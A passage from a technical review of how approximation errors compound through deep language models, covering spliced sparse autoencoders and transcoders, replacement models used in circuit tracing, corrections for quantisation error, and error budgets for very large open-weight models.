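| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 6.7% | 21.7% |

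Among the Pythia models, a rise in loss that looks small can correspond to a large drop in model size. With one SAE in its middle layer, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B on the same text, even though Pythia-1.4B is about a fifth of the size. These SAEs are fairly small and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger ones would probably do better.

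The share of variance explained overstates how well SAEs work even more than the share of loss recovered does. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. In these nine models, they make a single direction of the residual stream account for between 69% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors in the other directions. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the SAE's unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share reported for the whole. In Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is about 890, so an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total variance still misses about a third of the variance outside that direction.

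The size of this effect varies between released SAEs. In Google's 2025 Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction is typically 2.1 times the reported share. In the older Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, it is 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported share. In Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times the reported share, but this drops to about 1.03 times when Delisle and Tan exclude activations with extreme lengths, which make up less than 1% of the total.

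Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the main direction and added it back exactly after the reconstruction. This reduced the rise in loss from splicing by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 11% in the other models, so most of the rise comes from the rest of the activation. Even outside the main direction, unexplained variance poorly predicts how the rise in loss differs between models. Pythia-70M has the smallest unexplained share there but the second-largest rise in loss.

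### What the errors are made of

A large part of each SAE error follows from the activation, unlike random noise, which would rarely point the same way in different layers. Working with two sizes of Gemma 2 and with Llama-3.1-8B, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activations to SAE errors on about 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and about half in typical cases. A similar fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

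An SAE therefore tends to miss the same parts of the activation repeatedly. The residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so SAEs at neighbouring layers may miss the same component. If each SAE deletes that component completely, the second splice does little further harm, but if each only weakens it by 10%, ten splices leave about 35% of it. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable part of the error was not mostly due to a general tendency of SAEs to make activations too short.

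Larger SAEs mainly reduce the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same over a wide range of SAE sizes when the number of active directions was fixed. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable part contains features that a bigger SAE would eventually learn, and that the unpredictable part is partly something else. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

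SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that they do more harm than random errors of the same length, which suggested a flaw specific to SAEs. Two follow-ups, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared SAE errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. Depth analyses that use random noise therefore probably underestimate the damage from SAEs.

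Some of the damage is easy to repair. Chen and colleagues left the SAE unchanged and fine-tuned the language model around it by adding a small correction to the model's weight matrices. In the Gemma models, this removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss. Correcting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from correcting all later layers. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, compared several kinds of fine-tuning and found that they brought similar improvements, which were not additive when combined. He takes this as a sign that they all fix the same simple error.

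The errors also contain information that the model uses. Marks and co-authors described how Gemma-2-2B chooses between singular and plural verbs as a network of SAE features, with the SAE's error at each layer as an extra element. Removing the errors in the residual stream did far more damage than removing those in the outputs of the attention blocks and perceptrons. The damage alone doesn't show that the errors carry information, because later layers might simply work badly on activations unlike those they normally receive. In a later experiment, researchers inserted the errors from a sentence with a plural subject into the matching sentence with a singular subject. The model's preference moved towards the plural verb, so the errors must have included some information about the subject.

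### Several layers at once

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. In the first full set of SAEs for its residual stream, each SAE used alone kept the loss below about 3.6, compared with 3.3 for the original model. One reader objected that a rise of 0.3 was close to the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. He expected that using several SAEs together would make their errors add up, possibly worse than linearly, unless all the SAEs lost the same information and the later layers did not need it. The developer had not tried more than one at a time, but had noticed that errors from early layers spread to later ones.

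The loss increase from splicing into all layers at once can usefully be compared with the sum of the increases from splicing into each layer alone. Training brings a model close to a minimum of its loss, so for small errors the loss rises roughly with the square of the error. The squares of independent errors add, so the total increase should be close to the sum if the layers' errors are independent. Ordinary amplification by later layers doesn't change this, because each single-layer increase already includes it. A total above the sum suggests that errors reinforce each other, or that a splice works worse on an input that earlier splices have altered.

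The total can also be less than the sum, as it was for the four ordinary SAEs that Poduval and colleagues spliced into Pythia-1.4B. Overlapping errors could help explain this, since SAEs repeatedly miss the same parts of the residual stream.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a contrasting result for transcoders, which predict a perceptron's output from its input. Like an SAE, a transcoder writes its output as a sum of a few directions, but it replaces a computation as well as an activation. They trained one for each perceptron in a four-layer model, replacing only that perceptron during training. A single transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, depending on how many directions it could use. All four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats.

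Four times the loss increase from a single layer is 0.52 to 0.76 nats. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the total increase is 8% to 30% above this sum. Under the formula for partly correlated errors, an average correlation between layers of only 0.03 to 0.10 would produce that excess. With the same correlations, the total for 32 layers with equal individual increases would be about 1.8 to 4.1 times their sum, although errors that large would violate the formula's assumption of small errors.

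The difference from Pythia may arise partly because each transcoder replaces a separate contribution to the residual stream, whereas two SAEs on the stream can both lose the same contribution.

But residual-stream SAEs don't always overlap so conveniently. Chen and colleagues spliced different numbers of Llama Scope SAEs into the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Three of their results, before any fine-tuning, were:

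| SAEs | Spliced after layers | Loss | Rise per SAE, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 | about 1.5 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 0.77 |

The last column assumes that the original model's loss was at most 2.45, the loss that the model with three SAEs reached after fine-tuning. This is reasonable because the fine-tuning's only objective was to match the original model's predictions.

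These increases in loss are far above Delisle and Tan's 0.089 nats for one SAE in the same model. Three splices that each added that much would add 0.27 nats in total, but the actual increase is at least 1.1. The comparison is loose because the SAEs and the test text were different, and splices at layers such as 30 may add more loss on their own. Still, the individual increases would have to be several times larger than in the middle layer for the total to be a plain sum. With five SAEs, the model predicted worse than one that ignores the context and uses only how common each token is.

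Something besides the number of splices must matter, because five did more damage than seven. The seven did not include layers 6, 18 or 30, so one bad SAE, or one bad combination, could explain the difference. There may also be a threshold. An SAE trained only on clean activations may handle small disturbances but fail badly on large ones, and every later SAE then receives an even more abnormal input. Perhaps the five splices in Llama crossed such a threshold and the four in Pythia did not, but no experiment has tested this.

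### A model with every perceptron replaced

The best-known attempt to replace a whole stack of layers is a project at Anthropic, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the perceptron there and at every later layer. If $a^{k}$ lists the active features at layer k, the estimated output of the perceptron at layer l is

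$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{k\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^{k}.$$

Replacing all the perceptrons with these estimates gives a full replacement model. The attention blocks are unchanged, but they now receive a stream that contains the errors of all earlier estimates. The transcoder receives the same stream, although it was trained only on the original model's activations.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model whose first layer has no perceptron, so they had 17 to replace. Their largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its average reconstruction error was 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. This rate rose with transcoder size and was higher than for transcoders trained separately for each layer.

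The prompts were fairly hard, because the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match would probably be better on ordinary text. A 50% match can result from small failures at each layer. If each of the 17 replacements independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it on about half of the prompts.

In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave about 50% as the match for a complete replacement. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and the reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

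Results from image models suggest that the damage depends on how many tokens the replacement affects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes tests on two 12-layer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These models split an image into patches, with one token for each, and collect the result in an additional class token. Replacing all 12 perceptrons for the class token alone left accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing them for every token clearly reduced accuracy, although replacing only the last two layers' perceptrons for every token had almost no effect. Limiting the replacement to the class token probably does less damage because that token takes in information from the patch tokens at every layer, and the patch tokens then remain exact.

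Bushnaq and colleagues have the best result for a complete language model, though a very small one with 67 million parameters. Their method breaks each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For each token, it uses only the pieces that matter, about 205 of roughly 10,000. These pieces cover the attention blocks as well as the perceptrons, and using only them raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The four separately trained transcoders raise the loss more, even though they replace only the perceptrons. The team trained both the pieces and the transcoders to reproduce the model's final output, but it trained each transcoder with only its own perceptron replaced, and trained the pieces with random parts of many weight matrices partly switched off at once.

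A harder test shows how much that result depends on typical conditions. If the unused pieces don't matter, partly switching them on should make no difference. The team searched for the combinations that did the most harm. The predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 nats of relative entropy after 20 search steps and by 25 nats after 160. The gap between the average error and the worst case is about as large here as it is for guaranteed bounds.

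### Adding the missing error back

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues avoid the build-up of error. They run the original model on the prompt and record, for every layer and token, the difference between the perceptron's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They then add these differences to the replacement model as constants. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each token reads from every other) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls a version with this kind of correction a local replacement model.

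The local model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. The first corrected layer gives the right output, so the next layer receives the right input, and so on through the last layer. In the recursion, a constant cancels each local error at the layer where it arises, so no error is carried forward. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used the same idea to restore the outputs of a Gemma model with an SAE after every layer.

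An exact match of this kind is no evidence that the features explain the model, because even useless features would match once the constant error terms made up the difference. Interpreting a published match rate therefore requires knowing whether the replacement model included error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for its replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. If that replacement ran without error terms, it did far better than Anthropic's, but if it included them, a near-perfect match would be automatic.

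The constants stop being correct as soon as anything changes. Suppose a researcher disturbs both models in the same way, for example by strengthening one feature. Let $d_l$ be the resulting change in the original model at layer l and $\hat d_l$ the change in the local replacement, and let $J_l$ and $\hat J_l$ be the Jacobians of their layers. For small changes,

$$\hat d_{l+1}-d_{l+1}\approx \hat J_l\,(\hat d_l-d_l)+(\hat J_l-J_l)\,d_l .$$

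The difference between the two responses follows the original recursion. It passes through each layer, and each layer adds to it because the layer's replacement reacts slightly differently. The constants remove the error in the activations but not the error in how the activations respond to a change.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this build-up. One layer after a disturbance, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, so the difference was about 63% as large as the response. Over further layers, the responses gradually diverged in direction. The error in their size grew much faster, and was worse with larger transcoders. The team suspects that the fixed normalisation divisors cause the size error, since normalisation in the original model would shrink a response that grew too large.

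The local model's short-range predictions are therefore more reliable than its long-range ones. When the team removed features one at a time from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the local model predicted. That is high enough to suggest which features affect which, but not to predict by how much.

### What the error terms leave unexplained

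In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw from the local model, features have inputs and outputs, but error terms have only outputs, so they affect later features without being explained themselves. Two scores measure how much the diagrams rely on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important features that comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output, and excludes influence that starts at an error term.

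For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

Depth can explain most of that gap. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from known sources, the known share over a path of 2.3 steps is 0.8 to the power 2.3, or 60%. For the separate transcoders, with 78% known at each step, it is 0.78 to the power 3.7, or 40%. Both are close to the measured scores. The agreement may be partly luck, because the path lengths were measured on a different prompt, but the calculation shows how a modest unexplained share at each step can leave most of a long computation unexplained.

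Averages also hide prompts where the method fails entirely. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Little of the transcoder's training data resembled such text. This failure matters for safety work because people who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

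Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap, which no error term shows. The diagram can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model had recognised that option as correct.

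The shorter paths of a cross-layer transcoder may not match the real computation either. For a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating one another through seven steps, while the cross-layer version showed a single feature at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that this is easier to read but may hide a process that takes place over several layers. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this in a toy model whose computation the researchers knew in advance. A cross-layer transcoder gave the right outputs but replaced a chain of several logical steps with a sum of one-step rules, and a common penalty for using too many features encouraged the change. Fewer steps leave fewer places for error to build up, but the explanation can describe a shallower computation than the model performs.

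## Whether to fit each layer alone or the whole chain

Splicing many SAEs or transcoders into a model did far more damage than splicing in one, but researchers had fitted nearly all of them one layer at a time, on activations from the unmodified model. Some of the compounding may therefore come from the fitting rather than from depth. Experiments with SAEs and with low-precision weights suggest that fitting each layer to work with the others reduces the final error but doesn't eliminate it. An approximation fitted to the model's final output may also no longer describe how the model computes that output.

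### Exact inputs in fitting, inexact inputs in use

Fitting a layer alone means choosing the approximation $\hat f_l$ that minimises the first of these errors, and fitting it to the chain means minimising the second:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \hat f_l(h_l)-f_l(h_l)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\,\lVert \hat f_l(\hat h_l)-f_l(h_l)\rVert^2 .$$

As before, $h_l$ is the exact input and $\hat h_l$ the approximate one. The difference between them matters even for an approximation that copies its layer perfectly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1, and earlier errors have made $\hat h_l$ 10% larger than $h_l$. A perfect copy passes the error on, while an approximation fitted to the chain removes it by multiplying by about 0.909.

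Tests on clean inputs can miss most of the loss that SAEs add when they are chained. Poduval and colleagues spliced SAEs into four, five or seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. With their residualised SAEs, explained below, the loss rose by only 0.026 to 0.058 nats when every SAE received activations from an unmodified run. When each SAE received activations already altered by the earlier ones, the loss rose by 0.743 to 1.093 nats, at least 12 times as much. In the clean-input test, the last SAE overwrites the whole residual stream with its reconstruction of clean activations, so errors that the earlier SAEs caused in the layers in between never reach the output.

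Henry's corrections to covariance propagation worked well for the same reason: he fitted them to the states that the chain actually reached.

### Correcting carried error in quantised models

The best measurements of this effect come from quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Layer-by-layer methods run sample text through the model and round each layer's weights in a way that keeps its outputs on that text accurate.

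GPTQ, a widely used method, goes through the layers in order and gives each one the output of the layers it has already quantised. If $\hat X$ is that input, W the original weights and $\hat W$ the rounded ones, GPTQ minimises

$$\lVert \hat W\hat X-W\hat X\rVert^2 .$$

The inputs are realistic, but the target $W\hat X$ contains the carried error, so nothing in the procedure removes it. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GPTAQ*, found that the error entering each block of LLaMA3-8B kept rising with depth under GPTQ. Their own method replaces the target with the original model's output, WX:

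$$\lVert \hat W\hat X-WX\rVert^2 .$$

*Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) uses the same idea, with an adjustable strength between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, reports perplexities that its authors gave for GPTQ at 3 bits per weight:

| Model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
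| Llama-2-7B | 10.88 | 7.90 | 8.17 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.86 | 4.10 | 4.77 |

The half-strength run on the larger model left one type of weight matrix uncorrected. Across five models, three precisions and four quantisation methods, the correction helped in 53 of 60 comparisons. The seven failures were all at 2 bits, where perplexity was above 1,000 with or without the correction.

*Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch inside single layers. GPTQ and GPTAQ round a weight matrix one column at a time and adjust the remaining columns to compensate. At each step, they try to match the output of the adjusted weights, which already differ from the original ones. Matching the original output at every step improved both methods.

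### How the benefit grows with depth

Guo calculates the effect of depth for an idealised case: networks with four neurons per layer, no nonlinear functions, and random rounding errors that are unrelated to the inputs. If one layer's rounding adds a squared error of ν, as a share of the signal, then L uncorrected layers give

$$(1+\nu)^L-1 .$$

With full correction, the total error stays close to ν at any depth, because each layer removes the error from earlier layers and leaves only its own. In simulations with 64 layers, correction made the squared error about 65 times smaller when ν was 0.0001 and about 400 times smaller when ν was 0.05.

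Guo proves that in linear networks with this kind of rounding, correction never increases the mean squared error. The proof doesn't extend to ReLU networks, and it depends on the errors being random. Suppose two layers each multiply by 1, and rounding changes the factors to 1.1 and 0.9. The errors nearly cancel, and the output is 0.99. Correction changes the second layer's target to 1/1.1, or 0.909. If rounding again lowers the second factor by 0.1, to 0.809, the output is 0.89, so correction increases the error from 1% to 11%. This example refutes a guarantee in *Quantization Error Propagation* that correction never does harm. Something similar happened in the contest networks, where exact covariances made the final estimate worse.

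Such cancellation seems to be rare in real models. Guo measured the overlap between rounding error and carried error in every weight matrix of two small language models, then divided it by the squared carried error that the layer could correct. Correction at half strength does harm when this ratio exceeds 0.75, but with ordinary rounding the ratio never exceeded 0.07.

Overfitting was a bigger problem. On text that Guo had not used for fitting, the corrections increased the local error in up to 19 of 207 weight matrices in one model and 12 of 46 in the other. Depth may make this worse. WaterSIC, which describes a related method, reports that the correction became less stable in the deeper layers of larger models, and that a search set the correction's strength close to zero for most deeper layers of Qwen3-8B.

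Judging each choice by the loss of the whole network doesn't reliably help either. Guo quantised two 8-billion-parameter models to 4 bits, choosing a strength of 0, ½ or 1 for each group of matrices by either a local rule, which minimised the group's own output error, or a full-network rule, which minimised the whole network's loss. On Llama-3-8B, the full-network rule did worse on new text in all six comparisons. In a follow-up, its loss was 0.021 nats lower than the local rule's on the text used to choose the strengths, but 0.075 nats higher on a novel. Using eight times as much text to choose the strengths cut the gap on the novel to 0.030 nats. On Qwen3-8B, the full-network rule still had the lower loss on new text in the follow-up, so the better rule depends on the model as well as the amount of data.

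### Trained layers already remove some of the error

Error doesn't always compound rapidly when each layer is fitted alone. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) rounded the weights of the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits without any calibration. Each rounded matrix differed from the original by about 9.5% of its size. The error in the final residual stream was only about 15% of the stream's length in one measurement, and about 25% averaged over three collections of text. Accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points.

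*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound that allows far more growth. If each of the 63 later blocks can enlarge an error by 10%, the first block's error could grow about 400-fold.

A randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-32B had almost the same rounding errors in its weights as the trained model, but its final relative error was 6.7 times as large. Chen, Beyer and colleagues trace much of this difference to the trained blocks, whose outputs change in a direction that partly opposes the error from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 blocks, this offset half of the squared error that the blocks added. In the random copy, the effect was almost zero.

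The team then made each block's error in blocks 17 to 48 perpendicular to the carried error, without changing its size, so that the two no longer opposed each other. This almost tripled the final relative error. Reversing the block's error wherever it had opposed the carried error made the final error 8.4 times as large.

The block's response to its disturbed input accounted for 99.9% of the opposition, and rounding its own weights contributed less than 0.1%. This agrees with the small overlaps Guo measured. In the recursion, the trained layers damp part of the carried error, but the local errors don't cancel one another. These figures exclude about 0.28% of token positions, where the damping failed and the errors became extreme.

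The same rounding procedure therefore compounds error much faster in one network than in another, which is evidence that fitting each layer alone isn't the only cause. Trained models can still accumulate error. Looped transformers run their input through the same layers several times, so they reuse the same rounded weights on every pass. *LoopQuant* (2026) tested two such models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, using 4 bits for both weights and activations. With conventional methods, the error built up from pass to pass. At one stage, the error vector was more than 1.2 times as long as the exact activation vector for several layers.

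### Training SAEs on the final output

SAEs cause larger errors than 4-bit rounding, and the usual training objective ignores what later layers do with them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three objectives. Let $a_l$ be the activation at layer l, c the SAE's list of coefficients, and y the model's output probabilities, with hats for the values after splicing:

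$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{local}}&=\lVert a_l-\hat a_l\rVert^2+\phi\lVert c\rVert_1,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{end-to-end}}&=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\lVert c\rVert_1,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{downstream}}&=\mathcal L_{\text{end-to-end}}+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a_k-a_k\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The term with φ penalises large coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. KL is the relative entropy between the outputs with and without the SAE. The downstream version also penalises differences in the activations at every later layer, but not at layer l. The language model's weights stay fixed in all three.

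On GPT-2 small, whose loss was 3.139, SAEs with roughly equal numbers of active directions raised the loss by these amounts:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.228 | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

Giving the local SAEs more directions or twice as much training data did not noticeably close the gap at layer 6. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

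A method that needs less compute gives slightly larger gains. Karvonen trains an SAE on reconstruction error as usual, then adds the relative entropy to the loss for the last 25 million tokens, which are between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The relative entropy is scaled so that both terms carry equal weight.

Braun and colleagues inserted each SAE into the model on its own, so their gains come from accounting for the model's later layers, not from fitting several SAEs to one another. Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer decomposition came closer to fitting the whole chain.

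### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval and colleagues designed residualised SAEs for use in chains. For each pair of neighbouring splice points, they first fit a linear map that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The later SAE then learns only the remainder:

$$r_{m+1}=h_{m+1}-(A_m h_m+b_m).$$

The training loss is the mean squared error in reconstructing r, rescaled to a standard size, with about k directions active. To rebuild the full activation, the method adds the SAE's output to the prediction from the previous reconstruction:

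$$\hat h_{m+1}=A_m\hat h_m+b_m+\hat r_{m+1}.$$

To see why this helps, suppose that $\hat h_m$ has an error $e_m$, and that the model's layers transform this error just as $A_m$ does. The activation at the next splice and the prediction then both contain the error $A_m e_m$, so subtracting the prediction from the activation leaves the clean remainder. The SAE therefore receives the kind of input it was trained on. Earlier errors still travel down the chain, but they no longer cause new errors in later SAEs. Real layers are not linear, so the errors cancel only partly.

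In the chained test on Gemma-2-9B, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.591 to 2.371 nats, while residualised ones raised it by 0.743 to 1.093. Even the smallest of these increases means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by more than half. In Pythia-1.4B, residualised SAEs did better in the chain with 160 or 320 active directions, but ordinary ones did better when very few were active.

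The comparison may also favour residualised SAEs because each reconstruction builds on all the earlier ones. In the seven-layer Gemma test, the last reconstruction could draw on about 1,120 active directions, while an ordinary SAE had only its own 160. A fairer test would give both methods the same total number of active directions.

### Limiting the connections between SAEs

When researchers train SAEs separately, a feature in one layer can appear to influence many features in the next, partly because neighbouring SAEs divide up the same information differently. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measured this by ranking the connections between two SAEs and removing all but the strongest n. They recorded how much the model's predictions changed for each n and took the area under the resulting curve. A small area means a few connections are enough to keep the predictions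 close to the original.

They compared ordinary SAEs, trained only on reconstruction error, with two alternatives. Jacobian SAEs add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert J\rVert_1 ,$$

where J contains the derivatives of the later SAE's coefficients with respect to the earlier one's. Staircase SAEs keep the ordinary loss but share weights. Each can use the directions of all earlier SAEs as well as a new set, so a feature that persists through the stream can keep the same direction.

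On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs lowered the total score across the perceptrons by 8.5%. They did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Staircase SAEs lowered the score by about 60% across perceptrons with their residual connections and 63% across whole transformer blocks, but only when the score was divided by the number of possible connections. That adjustment favours staircase SAEs because they get wider at each layer. The third and fourth staircase SAEs have 12 times as many possible connections between them as two SAEs of the basic width. Without the adjustment, staircase SAEs scored worse than ordinary ones in three of the four layers in the perceptron test.

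Sparser connections might give an error in one feature fewer ways to spread. But Fillingham and colleagues tested pairs of SAEs, not whole chains, so their results don't establish that error accumulates more slowly.

### The same output by a different route

A quantised model only needs to produce the right output. An interpretability researcher also needs the approximation to reach that output in the same way as the original model. Training on the final output doesn't ensure this, because many different activations at one layer can lead to the same prediction. For example, an end-to-end SAE could learn a direction that triggers a computation in a later layer that the original model doesn't use on that input. Its features would then predict the output well but misdescribe the model. The cross-layer transcoder that turned a toy model's chain of logical steps into one-step rules shows that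 this kind of failure can happen.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the loss by similar amounts. The local SAE used 69 active directions per token, the end-to-end one 28 and the downstream one 37. The end-to-end SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the local SAE did. Karvonen likewise notes that training on relative entropy alone tends to make reconstruction worse.

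Reconstructed activations can be far from the originals even when the network computes its output in the same way. An SAE trained to match the output isn't penalized for dropping parts of the residual stream that never affect it, but whatever the SAE drops at layer 6 also counts as error at later layers. Braun and colleagues found one such direction, which the local SAE reproduced even though it had little effect on the output.

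In a second test, which is harder to explain away, they retrained each type of SAE from a different random starting point. The local and downstream SAEs found similar features in both runs, but the end-to-end SAEs found quite different ones. Two different sets of features that produce the same output can't both be the ones the model uses, so an end-to-end feature may depend as much on the SAE's random starting point as on the model.

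The downstream SAE seems to avoid most of the problem. Its later activations were about as close to the original ones as the local SAE's. That result is partly built in, since its loss penalises the difference, but the loss does not reward finding the same features twice. The downstream SAE needs about a third more active directions than the end-to-end SAE. By automated scores, its features were at least as easy to interpret as the local SAE's.

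Residualised SAEs involve a similar trade-off. With 40 active directions in Pythia-1.4B, a classifier using their five most useful features reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues also tested whether switching off features linked to an irrelevant attribute would remove its influence and keep the relevant information. But on this test, ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight comparisons. With 160 active directions and features switched off at every spliced layer, the scores were −0.013 for ordinary SAEs and −0.124 for residualised ones, which suggests that switching off the residualised features also removed information the task needed.

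## What this implies for frontier-scale models

The largest open-weight models are far wider than they are deep, a shape that suits cumulant propagation in random networks. But their weights aren't random, and even in much smaller trained models, replacing every layer with an approximation has greatly reduced accuracy. Sampling and partial analyses avoid most of the compounding, but each leaves important safety questions unanswered.

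### The shapes of large models

Developers of open-weight models publish each model's layer count and residual stream width. The figures below come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model cards *Kimi-K2.5* and *Kimi K3*. *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* (2026) gives the dimensions of the older DeepSeek-V3.

| Network | Parameters | Layers | Width | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 1/118 |
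| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 1/118 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 4,096 | 1/95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 1/118 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 1/77 |
| ARC contest, Phase 1 | 2 million | 32 | 256 | 1/8 |
| ARC contest, Phase 2 | 17 million | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 |

Models can grow a lot without getting deeper. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but the same number of layers and the same width. The growth came from its experts, which are small perceptrons within each layer. A router picks a few of them for each token.

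The shapes of closed frontier models aren't public. *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* (Raschka, 2026) notes that even the technical reports for open-weight models have become less detailed, so Raschka turns to the published weights, which isn't possible for closed models. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading closed models of July 2026 on many benchmarks, so that level of performance doesn't seem to require a network much deeper than K3's.

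All five models have a lower depth-to-width ratio than either contest network. The comparison is less favourable if each layer counts twice, once for attention and once for its perceptrons, which raises the ratio to 1/59 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1/39 for Kimi K3.

Either layer count would be encouraging for a random ReLU network. At width 256, covariance propagation and sampling were equally accurate for the same compute at about 32 layers. If that depth grows as the square root of the width n, as the (L/n)ᴷ conjecture implies for K = 2, it would be about 170 layers at width 7,168.

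This reasoning depends on random weights, which leave neurons only weakly correlated, typically by about 1/85 at width 7,168. Training creates much stronger correlations. In the nine language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction held at least 69% of the variance at a middle layer. The participation ratio, a common measure of how many directions the variance is spread across, is therefore at most 2.1 at any width.

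### An error budget for 100 layers

Suppose an analysis of a 100-layer model can tolerate a final error of 5%, and every layer has the same gain and the same local error. The largest local error it can allow is:

| Gain per layer | Coherent errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.0019% | 0.012% |
| 1.00 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 1.6% |

At gain 1, an average correlation of 0.1 between layers' errors cuts the per-layer error allowance from 0.5% to 0.15%. The gain has an even larger effect. Raising it from 0.95 to 1.05 makes the allowance for coherent errors about 130 times smaller, so a researcher would need to know the average gain to within about 1% to set a useful allowance.

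These percentages are relative to the whole residual stream, and each layer adds only part of it. If 100 layers add unrelated vectors of equal length, each vector is a tenth as long as their sum. A 20% error in one layer's contribution is then 2% of the final stream, which is still larger than every figure in the table. For comparison, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

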